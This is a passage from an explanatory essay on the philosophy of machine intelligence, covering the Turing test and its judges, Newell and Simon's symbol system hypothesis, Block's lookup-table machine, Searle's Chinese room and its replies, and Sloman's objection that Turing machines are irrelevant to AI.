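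A more practical difficulty is that the test relies on human judges, who make mistakes. Block points to ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind about him. ELIZA had no intelligence but was remarkably good at fooling people in short conversations. Judges can also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because of its style.

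Researchers disagree about whether language models have passed the Turing test. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that they have, when prompted to adopt a persona. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues followed Turing's instructions more closely and found that only one participant mistook the model for a person. They used GPT-4, first released in 2023, so their result is weak evidence about current models. But it suggests that the outcome depends heavily on how researchers run the test.

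### The symbol system hypothesis

In 1976 Newell and Simon proposed a criterion for intelligence that concerns the inside of a machine. They hypothesized that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Such a system, for example a programmed computer, contains physical patterns that serve as symbols, combines them into larger structures, and has processes that create, copy, change and erase these structures. The structures can stand for things in the world or tell the system what to do.

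"Sufficient" means that any large enough system of this kind can be organised to act intelligently. This claim is close to the conclusion of the argument from Turing machines, but Newell and Simon presented it as an empirical hypothesis that did not follow from universality. "Necessary" means that anything intelligent, including a person, will turn out to be a symbol system.

Block's machine is a symbol system too, but it isn't a counterexample, because a system can have the means for intelligence without using them. Newell and Simon thought the task of intelligence was to avoid an exponential search. A good chess player, for example, considers only a few promising moves. The table avoids searching through possible replies only by using an exponential amount of storage.

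The success of modern AI systems supports the claim of sufficiency, since they run on digital computers. It supports the claim of necessity less, because neural networks work by adjusting and combining large arrays of numbers, many of which don't individually stand for anything. Brains may work similarly.

### The Chinese room

Block objected to one very simple kind of program, but Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* that no program, however sophisticated, is enough for understanding. In his example, an English speaker who knows no Chinese is alone in a room with a rule book in English. The speaker follows the rules to write Chinese characters in response to others, identifying them only by shape. People outside send in questions and get replies as good as a native speaker's, but the person in the room doesn't understand a word of the conversation. According to Searle, a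 computer running the same program wouldn't understand it either.

The most common answer, the systems reply, is that the person is only part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and leave the room, and that the whole system would then be inside the person, who still wouldn't understand Chinese.

But the person's ignorance doesn't settle whether the program they are running understands. McDermott says Searle picks out one part of a computer, imagines a person doing its job, and then treats the person's ignorance as the computer's. This seems right, since nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese. The objection shows that Searle's argument is inconclusive, but it doesn't show that the system understands.

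According to the robot reply, the program would understand if it controlled a robot whose cameras and arms connected its symbols to real objects. Searle responded that the camera signals would only give the person in the room additional meaningless symbols. In the brain simulator reply, the program reproduces the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a person opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes arranged like those neurons, and thought that nothing there would understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation lacks the brain's causal powers to produce understanding. But he did not explain what those powers are, so it is hard to tell whether a computer could have them.

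Block disagrees with Searle and thinks that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, if their states affect one another as ours do. In 1981, though, he suggested that a computer simulating a person's neurological or psychological processes would arguably not be intelligent. He later told Shieber that this went too far.

### Intelligence, understanding and consciousness

These disputes involve three questions: whether a machine can do what people do when they act intelligently, whether it understands what its words mean, and whether it is conscious. A machine might, for example, describe a toothache perfectly without ever having felt one.

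In the argument from Turing machines, calling a machine intelligent describes only what it can do, and no step involves understanding or experience. Searle allows that a program might answer as well as a native speaker, so his Chinese room is an objection to the argument only if intelligence includes understanding. Block uses "intelligence" to mean something like having thought or reason, which also requires more than good performance. Someone who prefers either of these meanings can reject step 4 and still accept that machines can do everything intelligent people do.

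The other questions matter for ethics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that moral and legal standing depend on inward states as well as outward behaviour, and that only beings with feelings can suffer certain harms.

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that a machine could not equal a brain unless it wrote poetry because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, and that the same applies to other people. He accepted that consciousness is mysterious, but did not think we had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

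### Sloman's objection

The philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman argues that Turing machines are irrelevant to artificial intelligence. Sloman (2002), in *The irrelevance of Turing machines to artificial intelligence*, traces computers to two much older kinds of machine, those that controlled physical processes and those that performed abstract operations such as arithmetic. He thinks computers could have developed from these without Turing's theory. Sloman (2003), in *The Irrelevance of Turing machines to AI*, adds that several popular AI textbooks hardly mentioned Turing machines, while Penrose explained them in detail to attack AI.

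Sloman mainly objects that the theory is about the wrong things. A universal machine can run any program, but there is no reason to think people or animals are that general. A Turing machine also does one thing at a time, whereas a mind has many processes that run at once and affect one another.

Sloman sketches a design with fast reactions, slower planning, and a layer that monitors the system's own thinking. Filters protect attention from distractions, and alarms can interrupt other processes, as when a driver planning a route has to brake at once because a child runs into the road. In *Beyond Turing Equivalence*, Sloman (1996) also objects that Turing's notion of computation is too general to explain the mind, since many computations involve nothing mental.

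Block's machine supports Sloman's argument. For an hour, its table could give exactly the same replies as a program with plans, memories and alarms that affect one another. Both are computable, but only the program is organised this way. If that organisation matters to intelligence, the theory of computability can't explain why.

Universality still has one use in the argument. If the processes in Sloman's design are computable, a single computer that is fast enough can run them all by switching rapidly between them. It can reproduce their interactions as well as their final answers. This is enough only if processes in software really affect one another, and Sloman himself thinks they do. In a chess program, for example, detecting a threat can change the plan.

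The argument can therefore show that a universal machine with enough time and memory can implement any computable form of organisation, but not which form makes a system intelligent. Petters and Jung (2021), in *Is the Church Turing Thesis a Red Herring For Cognitive Science?*, similarly accept the Church-Turing thesis but warn that the way people use it may lead researchers to abandon promising work on the mind too early.
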